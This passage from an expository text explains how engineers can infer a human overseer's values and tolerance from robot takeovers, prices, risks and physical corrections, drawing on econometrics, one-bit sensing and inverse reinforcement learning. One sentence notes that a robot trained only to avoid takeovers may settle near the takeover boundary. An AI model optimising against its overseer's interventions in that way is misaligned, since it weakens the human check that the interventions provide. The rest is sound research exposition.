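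Some apparent assumptions are only conventions that choose a unit. For example, we can set a positive tolerance to 1 because multiplying the values and the tolerance by the same positive number changes no takeovers. Other assumptions are claims, which rule out some overseers who could exist. A claim can therefore be false, even if no log could ever be used to detect the error.

Setting the noise scale to 1 is also a harmless convention, as long as the tolerance stays free. But setting both to 1 means assuming that the overseer's typical error is as large as their tolerance, which is false for someone with a tolerance of 3 and a noise scale of 2.

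A convention can also include a substantive assumption. As Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022) explain in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, researchers commonly fix the scale of a set of weights by setting one of them to 1, or to −1 if they expect the opposite effect. Although the size of that weight is a convention, choosing its sign assumes the direction of the effect, which could be wrong.

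### Value as a weighted sum of features

Suppose the engineer can measure the features of an action that matter to the overseer, and assumes that each one counts in proportion to its size. Let x be the room a pass gives up compared with 100 cm, in steps of 10 cm, and let y be the delay in seconds. The overseer compares every pass with an immediate one at 100 cm, so the shortfall is

D = ux + vy,

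where u and v are unknown weights. Suppose also that the tolerance is constant.

This overseer begins to take over at 4 steps of lost room when there is no delay, and at 8 seconds of delay when the robot leaves the full metre. Both limits lie on the boundary, so 4u = 8v and u = 2v. Losing 10 cm is therefore as bad as waiting two seconds, but the overall scale of u and v is still undetermined. The engineer didn't really need to know the reference action either, because it affects only the takeover threshold, which is the same for both limits.

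With v set to 1 by convention, the overseer takes over when 2x + y exceeds 8. This rule predicts decisions about combinations the robot has never tried. After a 3-second wait, a 70 cm pass scores 9 and should trigger a takeover, while an 80 cm pass scores 7 and should not. The rule also ranks passing at 40 cm against waiting 20 seconds, which the robust method could not do. The close pass scores 12 and the wait scores 20, so the close pass is less bad.

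That last answer assumes the weighted sum holds far beyond the boundary, where takeovers provide no evidence about it. We can use takeovers to test whether the boundary itself is straight, for example by checking whether an 80 cm pass after 4 seconds lies on it. But an overseer with the same straight boundary might dread a 40 cm pass more than any delay. The original corridor overseer would not fit the assumption at all, because going from 80 to 60 cm adds 1 to their shortfall, while going from 60 to 40 cm adds 3.

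The claim that tolerance is constant can fail without leaving any trace. Suppose the overseer really minds 10 cm of lost room exactly as much as one second of delay, so the true shortfall is x + y. They are quicker to step in near people, and their tolerance falls from 8 by 1 for every 10 cm of lost room. They take over when

x + y > 8 − x,

which is the same as 2x + y > 8. This overseer and the one with constant tolerance make the same decision about every possible pass. The engineer will still conclude that room counts double. If the robot has to choose between passing at 40 cm and waiting 10 seconds, it will wait, because it scores these options at 12 and 10. The overseer's own shortfalls are 6 and 10, so they would have preferred the close pass.

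A weaker assumption gives a less precise answer but is easier to defend. Tang (2008), in *Binary Response with Bounded Median Dependence*, studies yes-or-no decisions in which the typical error can vary with the features within known limits. A tolerance that varies within known limits has the same effect. Suppose we know only that the tolerance at 60 cm is between half and all of the tolerance at 100 cm. Then 4u lies between 4v and 8v, so 10 cm of lost room is worth between one and two seconds. The limits have to come from outside the takeovers, and they could be wrong too.

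### Noise as a unit of value

If random errors follow a known distribution, takeover frequencies can reveal the sizes of value gaps without any features. Inverting Φ in the noisy threshold rule turns each frequency into a position relative to the boundary, in units of the noise scale. For the original corridor overseer, with a tolerance of 3 and a noise scale of 2, the frequencies of 7%, 16%, 31%, 84% and 99.9% become −1.5, −1, −0.5, 1 and 3.

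The gaps between those positions are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 noise units. The true gaps in value are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the method recovers all of them up to a common scale. It also rules out the stretched overseer from earlier, because with the same noise that overseer would take over in about 46% of passes at 80 cm, not 16%.

Tolerances measured in noise units are hard to compare between people. If one overseer's tolerance is 1.5 units and another's is 3, the second may be more forgiving or may just make smaller errors. Even for one person, the method depends on knowing how the noise is distributed. The stretched overseer could produce the original frequencies exactly if 53% of their errors fell between −0.1 and 0.1 and 7% were above 3. That distribution would be odd, but the frequencies alone can't rule it out.

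Luo and colleagues simulate an overseer who errs 5% of the time at any distance. An engineer who wrongly assumed bell-curve noise would be badly misled, as the inferences in the table show.

| Passing distance | True shortfall | Takeovers with bell-curve noise | Inferred position | Takeovers with flat 5% error | Inferred position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 0 | 7% | −1.5 | 5% | −1.6 |
| 80 cm | 1 | 16% | −1 | 5% | −1.6 |
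| 60 cm | 2 | 31% | −0.5 | 5% | −1.6 |
| 40 cm | 5 | 84% | 1 | 95% | 1.6 |
| 20 cm | 9 | 99.9% | 3 | 95% | 1.6 |

With flat errors, the engineer concludes that the overseer sees no difference between 40 and 20 cm, and that 3.3 noise units separate the accepted passes from the rejected ones. That figure reflects only the error rate. It would be 4.7 if the overseer erred 1% of the time and 1.7 if they erred 20% of the time. More data would make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer.

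A mixture of the two kinds of error also distorts the gaps. Suppose the overseer has bell-curve noise but also looks away 5% of the time and never takes over while looking away. The takeover frequencies at 40 and 20 cm drop to 80% and 95%, and the inferred gap between these passes shrinks from 4 to about 1.6.

We don't know which kind of error people make. An engineer who fitted the noisy threshold rule to the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues would probably conclude that people barely distinguish good actions from bad ones, when they may have been watching progress instead. Teegavarapu and colleagues' progress rule also has flat errors, with one takeover probability below the cutoff and another above it. If that rule is right, takeover frequencies don't reveal how disappointing the robot's progress was.

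### Assuming only that errors are balanced

Manski's zero-median condition requires only that errors be as likely to push the overseer towards a takeover as away from one. The takeover rate then crosses one half at the boundary, so the engineer can find the distance at which this happens for each of several delays. For the overseer who takes over when 2x + y exceeds 8, the crossings are at 60 cm with no delay, 70 cm after 2 seconds, 80 cm after 4 and 90 cm after 6. Two extra seconds of delay therefore matter as much to the overseer as 10 cm of lost room, which gives the relative weights. The first crossing also gives the tolerance, as 40 cm of lost room, but the overall scale remains unknown.

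Manski's proof needs one feature that varies continuously and widely, and this example shows why. With a 12-second delay, the crossing would be at 120 cm. If the corridor has no room to pass at that distance, the robot never gets near the boundary at that delay, and the earlier result about data far from the boundary applies. The shorter delays still supply enough crossings in this example. With many features, there may be no crossings from which to recover some of the weights unless the distance varies very widely.

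The proof also assumes unlimited data. Rosen and Ura (2024) observe in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* that a real data set contains finitely many combinations of features, so it can never meet Manski's requirement by itself. They define the set of weights that would remain possible if the observed combinations were the only ones, and prove that no valid statistical test can reliably reject a value in that set. Their own test is valid at any sample size. The standard estimator for Manski's model also converges slowly, at the cube-root rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* that a smoother version reaches the usual square-root rate under conditions they describe as nontrivial.

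We are still assuming that the overseer's errors are balanced, and inattention can make that false. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, asks what kinds of behaviour would justify a cutoff of one half. She finds that limited attention and asymmetric errors can both move the cutoff. Suppose our overseer looks away in 20% of passes and never takes over in those. At the boundary, they then take over in 40% of passes instead of 50%. If they also took over for no reason in another 20% of passes, the two faults would cancel and the cutoff would return to one half.

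An engineer who wrongly uses one half for the inattentive overseer will put the boundary in the wrong place. If the noise scale equals 3 seconds of delay, the engineer will estimate the tolerance at 9 seconds instead of 8, and every crossing will move about 5 cm closer to the person. This error doesn't affect the estimated relative weights, because all the crossings move by the same amount. But if the overseer's attention wandered more during long delays, the crossings at long delays would move furthest, which would distort the relative weights and make the engineer underestimate how much the overseer minds waiting.

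An overseer's values are harder to infer when the overseer has a third option, such as an emergency stop as well as a takeover. Komarova shows that when people overlook some of their options, opposite rankings of three or more options can produce the same choice frequencies. Certain balances in what people notice prevent this, but the conditions get stricter as options are added.

### When features come in steps

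Many robots choose from a few preset behaviours, so no feature varies continuously. Suppose ours can pass only at 100, 70 or 50 cm, after a delay of 0, 5 or 10 seconds. Let w be the number of seconds of delay that 10 cm of lost room is worth, and T the tolerance in seconds. The true values are 2 and 8. After unlimited observation under balanced errors, the engineer knows which of the nine combinations trigger takeovers more than half the time. Four of them determine what remains possible:

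| Pass | Usual decision | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cm after 5 s | no takeover | T > 5 |
| 100 cm after 10 s | takeover | T < 10 |
| 70 cm, no delay | no takeover | 3w < T |
| 50 cm, no delay | takeover | 5w > T |

These limits leave w anywhere between 1 and 3.3.

A range can still be enough to predict a decision. Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, calculate the lowest and highest scores an untried case could have under any weights that fit the data. If both lie on the same side of the boundary, the prediction is safe. If not, their rule declines to classify the case, or picks an answer at random when it has to give one. They prove that declining minimizes worst-case regret when it is allowed and risks no more than a wrong guess.

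This overseer's score is wx + y − T, and a positive score predicts a takeover. For a 60 cm pass after 3 seconds, the score lies between 1 and 6.3, so the overseer will usually take over. For a 90 cm pass after 2 seconds, it lies between −6 and −1.3, so they usually won't. For an 80 cm pass after 3 seconds, it lies between −3 and 1.3, so the prediction could go either way and the robot would do better to ask. Computing each pair of limits means solving two linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, whereas finding the exact maximum score estimate is computationally hard.

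In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Khan and colleagues examine what happens when a preset option lies exactly on the boundary. In principle, this is a useful coincidence. If the robot's options also include a 60 cm pass with no delay, the overseer takes over in exactly half of these passes, so 4w = T, and the possible range for w shrinks to between 1.25 and 2.5.

The standard estimator can't use this information. In any real log, the observed rate will be slightly above or below one half by chance. If it is above, the estimator requires 4w to be at least T, and w can be anywhere from 1.25 to 3.3. If it is below, the estimator requires 4w to be less than T, and w can be anywhere from 1 to 2.5. Khan and colleagues prove that the estimate need not converge with more data and can keep falling at random into one of a few regions, each with the correct answer on its edge.

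Their remedy is to repeat the estimate on many smaller random samples from the log. Each estimate gives a region of possible weights, including its edges, and the method keeps only the weights that appear in more than a chosen fraction of these regions. The fraction must be above one half. In this example, about half of the samples would give each region, and the two regions overlap only at the edge where 4w = T, so the method keeps only that edge, which is the correct set.

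Near-ties matter as well as exact ones, because a rate of 50.5% is hard to tell from a tie in a log with a thousand such passes. A robot trained only to avoid takeovers may also settle close to the boundary, as it could under the flat-error rule.

### MILE as a full set of assumptions

Korkmaz and Bıyık combine several claims in MILE, their method for learning from takeovers. They start with how the overseer would act. In situation s, the probability that the overseer would choose action a is

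π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Better actions are more likely, but the overseer sometimes chooses a worse one.

They also assume that the overseer has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. The overseer therefore relies on a prediction, which the researchers call a mental model of the robot. If m(s) is the average value of the actions the overseer expects from the robot, and a is what they would do themselves, they take over with probability

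Φ(Q(s,a) − m(s) − c).

Here c represents the effort of taking over and serves as the tolerance. The overall chance of a takeover is the average of this probability over the actions the overseer might choose.

With the original corridor values of 0, −1, −2, −5 and −9, and c = 3, the overseer would pass at 100 cm 66% of the time, at 80 cm 24% and at 60 cm 9%. The probability that they take over depends on what they expect the robot to do, not on what it was actually about to do. It is 90% if they expect the robot to pass at 40 cm, 11% if they expect 60 cm, and 54% if they think the two equally likely.

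These assumptions deal with every unknown discussed so far:

| Unknown | What settles it in MILE | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Value scale and sizes of gaps | How often the overseer would choose each action | The unit is a convention, the formula a claim |
| Reference action | The action the overseer would take | Claim |
| The robot's action as the overseer sees it | A learned mental model | Claim |
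| Noise scale | Set to 1 | Claim |
| Tolerance | c, set by hand | Claim |

Setting the noise scale to 1 is normally a convention, but here the formula for the overseer's own actions has already fixed the unit of value. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the overseer is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. Setting the scale to 1 is therefore an assumption about how large the overseer's errors about when to step in are, relative to the randomness in their own actions.

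Korkmaz and Bıyık adjust both numbers for each task because, they explain, the probabilities their networks produce vary in scale between tasks. They set c to 3 and the noise scale to 1 for a lunar lander simulation, 150 and 200 for pressing a button, and 70 and 100 for a real robot arm. In the simulations, they also tuned c to keep takeovers below 30% of the time. Since c is chosen to make the method work, it shouldn't be read as a measurement of anyone's tolerance.

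The takeover decisions alone couldn't determine c, because the mental model can compensate for a wrong value. An overseer with a c of 3 who expects a 40 cm pass, worth −5, takes over exactly as often as one with a c of 0 who expects a 60 cm pass, worth −2. In the real-robot experiments, the researchers showed people three runs of the robot beforehand and used the same runs to start training the mental model. This gives the model a sensible starting point, but nobody measured what the participants expected.

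The record of the overseer's own actions causes a subtler problem because it over-represents good ones. Under the takeover rule, an overseer who has a good action in mind is more likely to step in. Suppose the corridor overseer expects a 60 cm pass. They are 2.7 times as likely to favour 100 cm as 80 cm, but 100 cm appears 19 times as often as 80 cm among their takeovers. MILE's formula for recorded actions ignores this selection, so fitting it to those actions alone would put the gap in value between the two passes at 2.9 instead of 1.

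MILE can still train robots well. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested it on the lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks, where it had the best or joint-best success rate after one round of training. In a longer test on two of the arm tasks, it took at most ten rounds to match the expert that supplied the takeovers, and then outperformed it. But the simulated overseers followed MILE's own rule for when to take over, so these results show how well the method works when its assumptions about timing are true.

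The tests with people are more informative. In one, a real robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, with a person ready to take over. The robot reached 80% success after four rounds, which took 12 runs with takeovers, while the competing methods barely improved. In a separate study on the same task, ten people supervised the robot with no instructions about how often to step in. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. That last rule is easy to beat, though it would still be right 60 to 70% of the time, since people were in control for 30 to 40% of the time.

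Good predictions support the assumptions as a whole but don't confirm each one, because different combinations of expectations and tolerance predict the same takeovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their rule uses only the current situation, while people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. They also assume that the overseer accurately predicts what the robot will do.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' findings about stalled progress point to the first of these weaknesses. But their participants may have had progress in mind from the start. According to their description of the procedure, people stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress, and the instructions may have encouraged this.

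In a follow-up, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise robots trained by six different learning methods, and ranked the methods by final success. They then repeated the comparison with overseers simulated under each rule. The progress rule reproduced the human ranking exactly. The rule based on the current action's shortfall did not; it favoured HG-DAgger. The comparison covered only two simple tasks, but it suggests that a wrong assumption about when people step in can lead an engineer to choose the wrong training method.

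## Changing the cost or risk of an action by known amounts

An engineer who can change an overseer's working conditions can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. The engineer can add known amounts of cost or risk to an action and see when the overseer's decision about taking over changes. A shopkeeper can weigh flour in the same way on a balance scale, which shows only which pan is heavier, by adding known weights until it tips.

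### Recovering size from yes-or-no answers

The mathematics comes from one-bit compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a list of unknown numbers, x, from yes-or-no measurements. In this subsection, a is a list of known numbers, one for each entry of x, rather than an action. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a weighted sum, written ⟨a,x⟩. For an overseer, x could be how much they mind lost room and delay, and a could be the amounts of lost room and delay in a pass.

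A one-bit sensor records only whether ⟨a,x⟩ is positive or negative. Doubling x doubles ⟨a,x⟩ but never changes its sign, so the signs cannot reveal the magnitude of x. At best they reveal the ratios between its entries. If the sensor first adds a known nonzero number b and records the sign of ⟨a,x⟩ + b, doubling x can change the sign. For example, if ⟨a,x⟩ = 2 and b = −3, the total is −1, and doubling x raises it to 1.

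*One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (Knudson, Saab and Ward, 2016) proves that a single value of b is enough to recover the length. If the entries of each a are independent standard normal draws, ⟨a,x⟩ is normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the length of x. With b = −1, the share of negative answers is Φ(1/length), which is 84% for a length of 1, 69% for a length of 2 and 54% for a length of 10. This share therefore determines the length. With b = 0, half the answers are negative whatever the length.

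The theorem requires known positive lower and upper limits, r and R, on the length of x, and sets b to −r. A number of measurements proportional to R⁴/(r²δ²) is then enough to estimate the length to within δ with high probability. Doubling R multiplies that number by 16, because the share of negative answers is close to 50% when x is long, and a small error in the share then causes a large error in the length. To recover the ratios as well, Knudson and colleagues draw a new b at random for each measurement and assume that a few entries account for most of x.

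Engineers call this use of known random numbers dithering. In *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues find that dithering reduces accuracy only slightly when extreme values are rare in the data, but noticeably more when they are common.

Choosing each b based on earlier answers works much better than fixing them all in advance. With random measurements and no adjustment, the error shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, as it did with random passes in the search for the corridor boundary. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that takes measurements in batches and uses the results of each batch to choose the next, so that it reduces the remaining uncertainty. The error then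 shrinks exponentially, as it did with bisection, until it reaches the level of the noise.

In *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals*, Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan (July 2026) prove a limit on how accurate unadjusted dithering can be. For lists with about k important entries and many small ones, m measurements, and values of b drawn evenly between −λ and λ, no method can guarantee an error much below (λk/m)^(1/3). As m grows, this bound shrinks as slowly as the error of the maximum score estimator. The proof constructs a list at about that distance from a list of zeros that gives exactly the same answers. If an adversary can also flip a fraction β of the answers, the unavoidable error grows by about λβ, so mistakes do more damage when b varies over a wider range.

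The cube-root limit matters mainly when there are very many features. For a list of n entries, the error can also fall as n/m, which is much faster when n is small, as it would be for an overseer who cares about only a few features. The theorem requires random values of b that are independent of the measurements, so it does not apply to methods that choose b adaptively.

### Charging for a takeover

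Nobody can add a number inside an overseer's head, but an engineer can attach a price to taking over, such as a fee deducted from a bonus. A takeover improves matters by the shortfall D, and a fee of c reduces that gain to D − c. The overseer therefore takes over when D − c > τ, or

D > τ + c.

MILE also includes a fixed cost of taking over, but here the overseer really pays it and the engineer varies the amount.

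In the corridor example, the overseer stops taking over from the 40 cm pass when the fee reaches 2, because 5 = 3 + 2. They stop taking over from the 20 cm pass when it reaches 6. The two passes therefore differ in value by 4 units. If the fee is in euros, the overseer would pay €4 to have the robot pass at 40 cm instead of 20 cm.

Raising the cost of a takeover reveals nothing about the accepted passes, because the overseer already leaves those alone. To measure them, the engineer has to pay the overseer for taking over, which is a negative cost. The table gives the cost at which each of the three earlier overseers would switch.

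| Passing distance | Original | Scaled | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | −3 | −30 | −3 |
| 80 cm | −2 | −20 | −0.2 |
| 60 cm | −1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| 40 cm | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 20 cm | 6 | 60 | 997 |

Each switching cost equals D − τ, so subtracting one switching cost from another in the same column gives the difference in value between the two passes. Changing the cost by known amounts therefore removes both the scaling and the stretching that ordinary takeovers leave undetermined.

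To find the tolerance τ, the engineer also has to know which action the overseer compares the robot's action with. When the robot takes that reference action, the shortfall is zero and the switching cost is −τ. The original overseer's reference action is the 100 cm pass, where the switching cost is −3, so the tolerance is 3. But an overseer who compares with the 80 cm pass and has a tolerance of 2 has the same five switching costs. To find this overseer's tolerance, the engineer would have to look at the row for 80 cm.

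The engineer could ask the overseer to drive through the corridor, then replay the recording as though the robot were driving. This would work if overseers compare the robot with what they would do themselves and drive as they intend to, but earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt that. Known changes to an action's cost or risk also leave the shifting in place, because the shifting doesn't change any shortfalls.

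Random errors in the overseer's judgment are easier to handle when the engineer can set a price on takeovers. At price c, the probability of a takeover becomes Φ((D − τ − c)/σ). With a noise scale of 2, the original overseer takes over from the 40 cm pass 84% of the time when takeovers are free, 50% when they cost 2, and 16% when they cost 4. The price at the 50% point gives the switching cost, and the spread around it gives the noise scale in units of cost. The engineer doesn't need to assume that the errors are normally distributed, because the takeover frequencies at many prices show their actual distribution. Manski's proof required one feature that varies continuously and widely, and a price can be that feature. Because the price's weight is known, it also fixes the scale that his method left open.

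Payments also help when the robot is well trained and rarely goes near the boundary. If it always passes at 80 cm, a payment of 2 moves the boundary to 80 cm, which makes the overseer's decisions informative again without making the robot drive any worse.

### Changing the reward for a whole task

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses the same principle to learn what a person wants across many tasks. In its model, the person has an unknown reward for being in each situation, and every task adds a known reward to it. For example, a robot car might earn a known reward for parking, while the person also has unstated views about boxing in the neighbours.

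When the learner can choose the tasks, it can find each unknown reward by bisection. Suppose a person assigns −0.3 to each moment a robot waits in a doorway and 0 to each moment it spends at its charging dock. With no added reward, they would send the robot to the dock. With 0.5 added for waiting, they would keep it in the doorway; with 0.25 they would send it to the dock, and with 0.375 they would keep it in the doorway. After these four tasks, the learner has narrowed the reward for waiting to between −0.375 and −0.25. Amin and colleagues prove that this method recovers every reward, including the scale, up to one constant added to all of them. That constant doesn't affect behaviour in any task.

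They also consider a person who steps in only when the robot's action is worth less than the best action by more than ε. This is the threshold rule with a tolerance of ε, except that the person then demonstrates what the robot should have done. If the robot has learned enough that no possible task could make the person step in again, its estimate of each reward is within ε of the truth. A more tolerant person therefore leaves the robot with a less accurate estimate of what they want.

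Changing the rewards is not enough if the robot has too little control over what happens. In the extreme case where every action has the same consequences, the person has no reason to prefer one to another, whatever rewards the engineer adds.

### Known risks

An engineer can also vary the chance that something goes wrong. Suppose a robot carries drinks, and a display shows the overseer the risk of each manoeuvre before it starts. The overseer begins to take over when the chance of a spill reaches 10%, or when the chance of a collision reaches 0.1%. If they weigh outcomes by probability and taking over is safe, the shortfall is the probability of the accident times the loss it would cause. At both switching points it equals the tolerance:

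0.1 × L(spill) = τ = 0.001 × L(collision).

A collision is therefore 100 times as bad as a spill. The engineer learns this without ever having to make either accident likely.

How bad a collision must be to justify a takeover depends heavily on how safely the overseer drives. If the overseer's own driving carries a 0.05% chance of a collision, taking over when the risk is 0.1% removes only half the risk. To justify the takeover, a collision must then be twice as bad as it would need to be if the overseer's driving carried no risk, which makes it 200 times as bad as a spill.

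Risks reveal less than prices do, because probabilities have no unit of value. If the robot aims for 100 cm but might slip to 40 cm, the original overseer takes over when the chance of a slip exceeds 60%, or 33% if the slip would be to 20 cm. The scaled overseer takes over at the same risks, but the stretched one takes over at 97% and 0.3%. Known risks therefore distinguish the original overseer from the stretched one but not from the scaled one. Knowing the size of one loss would determine the scale. For example, if the overseer regards a spill as a loss of €20, their tolerance is €2 and a collision counts as a loss of €2,000.

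Health economists use a similar method, the standard gamble, to measure how people value states of health. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the usual form, in which a person chooses between living in some state of health for certain and a gamble that brings perfect health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. If they are indifferent when p is 0.9, the state has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. The two ends of the scale are conventions, and the method assumes expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

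For the overseer, taking over is the certain option and letting the robot continue is the gamble. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, an interviewer offered patients either an intermediate result of breast reconstruction for certain or a gamble between their most and least preferred results. The interviewer then lowered the chance of the best result until the patient chose the certain one. In the same way, an engineer would raise the displayed risk until the overseer took over. The spill and the collision can be compared on the same scale because the overseer gives up the same amount by taking over in both tests.

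Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build standard gambles into an agent's environment. They first find the situations the agent likes most and least. From every other situation, the agent can stay put or take a gamble between those two, and bisection on the odds locates the point of indifference. This recovers all the rewards up to scale and an added constant. Adding known rewards, as in the 2017 paper, also fixes the scale.

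That method assumes an experimenter who can set any odds in any situation. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to one square might also value a second square along the way. Suppose new walls put the first square at least 11 steps away and the second at most 4. If the agent then heads for the second, its choice shows how the two rewards compare. In their simulations, where the largest reward was 10, even the best method using a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average.

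Changing the environment can also help when agents choose somewhat randomly. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that favour better actions but sometimes take worse ones. They prove that behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different values of the discount factor γ, determines the reward up to a constant. But their result uses the agent's full pattern of choices, and takeovers reveal much less than that.

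### How people respond to prices and risks

All these methods assume that overseers weigh an added cost or risk at exactly its stated size and that it changes nothing else. With real overseers, a higher cost may also reduce attention, since someone who rarely has reason to take over has less reason to watch. Suppose the original overseer, with a noise scale of 2, looks away in 10% of passes when takeovers cost about 2 and in 30% when they cost about 5 or 6. Takeovers then fall to 50% at a cost of 1.7 for the 40 cm pass and 4.9 for the 20 cm pass, so the engineer would estimate the difference in value at about 3.1 instead of 4. The engineer could again detect the inattention by including passes bad enough to justify a takeover at any of these costs, but it would be wrong to do this around real pedestrians, so the test should be run in a simulator.

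A price can also change what the overseer thinks their job is. They may read a fee as an instruction to interfere less, or a payment as a sign that the engineer wants more takeovers. If each price depends on their earlier decisions, they may take over now to get better prices later. Drawing the prices at random removes that incentive, but the engineer then learns more slowly than by choosing each price based on earlier decisions.

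A given fee or delay must also matter equally to the overseer throughout. A €2 fee may matter less after a well-paid morning, and a one-minute delay may matter more near the end of a shift. People may also mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it, which is why *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* estimates loss aversion together with the utilities from its gambles. If the corridor overseer minds a fee twice as much as they value an equal payment, they stop taking over from the 40 cm pass at a fee of 1 instead of 2. They still need a payment of 1 to take over from the 60 cm pass, so the gap between those passes appears to be 2 when it is really 3. Even if the value of money to each overseer stays constant, fees can't show which overseer minds a close pass more, because a poor overseer and a rich one may mind it equally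 but pay very different amounts to prevent it.

The greatest weakness of using risks is that people often misjudge small probabilities. If the overseer treats a 0.1% chance of a collision as 1%, but judges the chance of a spill correctly, a collision is only 10 times as bad as a spill to them, not 100. Experience may instead lead them to underestimate the risk. At a true risk of 0.1%, there is an 82% chance of seeing no collision in 200 manoeuvres, and an overseer who has seen none may stop believing the display. Some people may not understand the task at all. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* cites a study in which a standard gamble sent by post proved unworkable because many patients had trouble understanding it.

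Both methods can be used whether overseers judge single actions or longer stretches of behaviour, but the results mean different things in each case. If overseers react to stalled progress, as the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest, a switching cost measures how much they mind the whole recent stretch of behaviour, not just the last action.

An engineer can check some of these assumptions by varying prices and risks together. An overseer with a tolerance of €2 who regards a spill as a loss of €20 should start taking over at a 10% risk when takeovers are free, 20% when they cost €2 and 30% when they cost €4. Plotted against price, these risks form a straight line whose slope gives the loss from a spill. The risk at which the overseer starts taking over for free then gives the tolerance, provided the overseer compares the robot with a version of the same manoeuvre that carries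 no risk. If the line is not straight, the overseer is misjudging the probabilities, valuing the money unevenly, or changing in some other way as the price rises. A straight line supports the assumptions but does not prove them, because an overseer who mentally doubles every displayed risk would also produce one.

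## Corrections, comparisons, ratings and response times

Setting known prices and risks is a good way to measure an overseer's values, but it requires a controlled test. Other kinds of feedback are easier to collect, such as a push on the robot's arm, an answer to a question, a score out of five, or the time the overseer takes to answer. Each can provide information that takeovers don't, but none measures the overseer's tolerance by itself.

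### Corrections

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats an overseer's pushes on a moving robot as evidence of what the person wants. In its running example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee to a table, and someone sitting nearby pushes the arm down because it is holding the mug too high. Most robots give way to a push and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. The robot in the paper works out what path the person seems to want by bending its planned path smoothly around the point of contact, and then revises its estimate of the person's values.

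They write value as a weighted sum of features and subtract a cost for effort:

θ·φ − λ‖u‖².

Here φ lists the features, θ the person's weights, u the force they apply, and λ how much they mind applying it. After each push, the robot updates its estimate of the weights:

new θ = old θ + α[Φ(wanted path) − Φ(planned path)],

where Φ is the total of each feature along a path and α is a step size that the engineer chooses. A feature that increases along the wanted path gains weight, so the direction of a push shows which changes the person likes.

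The size of a push can also carry information, because pushing takes effort. Suppose the corridor robot is about to pass at 40 cm, and pushing it outwards by n steps of 20 cm takes effort that the overseer weighs at 0.5n². For the original overseer, moving it to 60, 80 or 100 cm gains 3, 4 or 5 in value against effort of 0.5, 2 or 4.5, so they stop at 60 cm. The scaled overseer gains 30, 40 or 50 for the same effort and pushes it all the way to 100 cm. Their pushes differ although their takeovers are identical. But if the scaled overseer also minds effort ten times as much, the pushes are identical too, so pushes show only how much an overseer values an outcome relative to effort. The effort term doesn't set a scale in Losey and colleagues' update, where it drops out because it doesn't depend on θ.

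The original overseer likes 100 cm best but stops at 60 cm, so the end point of a correction can be a poor guide to the reference action and can mislead an engineer about the order of values. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a correction. One assumes that the corrected path is better than every other path the person could have produced by pushing differently. The other assumes only that it is better than what the robot was going to do. For the original overseer, the stronger assumption is false unless it allows for effort, and the weaker one is true. Under either assumption, a correction reveals nothing about features that every possible push leaves unchanged. In their grid example, all the corrected paths still reach the goal, so the correction doesn't show how much the person values reaching it.

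People also change things by accident. Someone who pushes the mug towards the table may tilt it, and an overseer who pushes the corridor robot from 60 to 80 cm may slow it by two seconds. The update then gives more weight to room, but also treats the delay as something the overseer wanted. To reduce this unintended learning, Losey and colleagues assume that each push is meant to change only one feature. The robot works out how changing each feature's weight would change its best path, picks the feature whose predicted change best matches the push, and updates only that weight. If the person wants two changes at once, the robot can miss one of them.

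A series of pushes may be more informative than the same pushes taken separately, according to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021). For example, if an overseer pushes the robot out to 90 cm and then back to 80 cm, the pushes seem contradictory when taken one at a time, but together they suggest that the overseer wants about 80 cm.

All of this assumes that corrections are improvements, but those that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded were often poor and did not consistently raise the value of the robot's situation. Suppose 60% of corrections point the right way and their errors are independent. One correction then favours its direction by odds of 1.5 to 1, and ten that agree favour it by 58 to 1. An engineer can therefore still learn from poor corrections, but slowly. If the errors have a common cause, such as a joystick that pulls to the left, more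 corrections only make the engineer more confident in a false conclusion.

Teegavarapu and colleagues respond by treating corrections as suggestions. During training, their robot gets a bonus for actions the overseer took, which makes it more likely to try them, and the task's own reward then determines whether they were good. The robot values later situations using a second estimate that ignores the bonus, because otherwise the bonus would also reward the earlier behaviour that provoked the takeover. They report success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods. But the method relies on a separate measure of success, so it can't help an engineer trying to learn the overseer's values from corrections alone.

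### Comparisons

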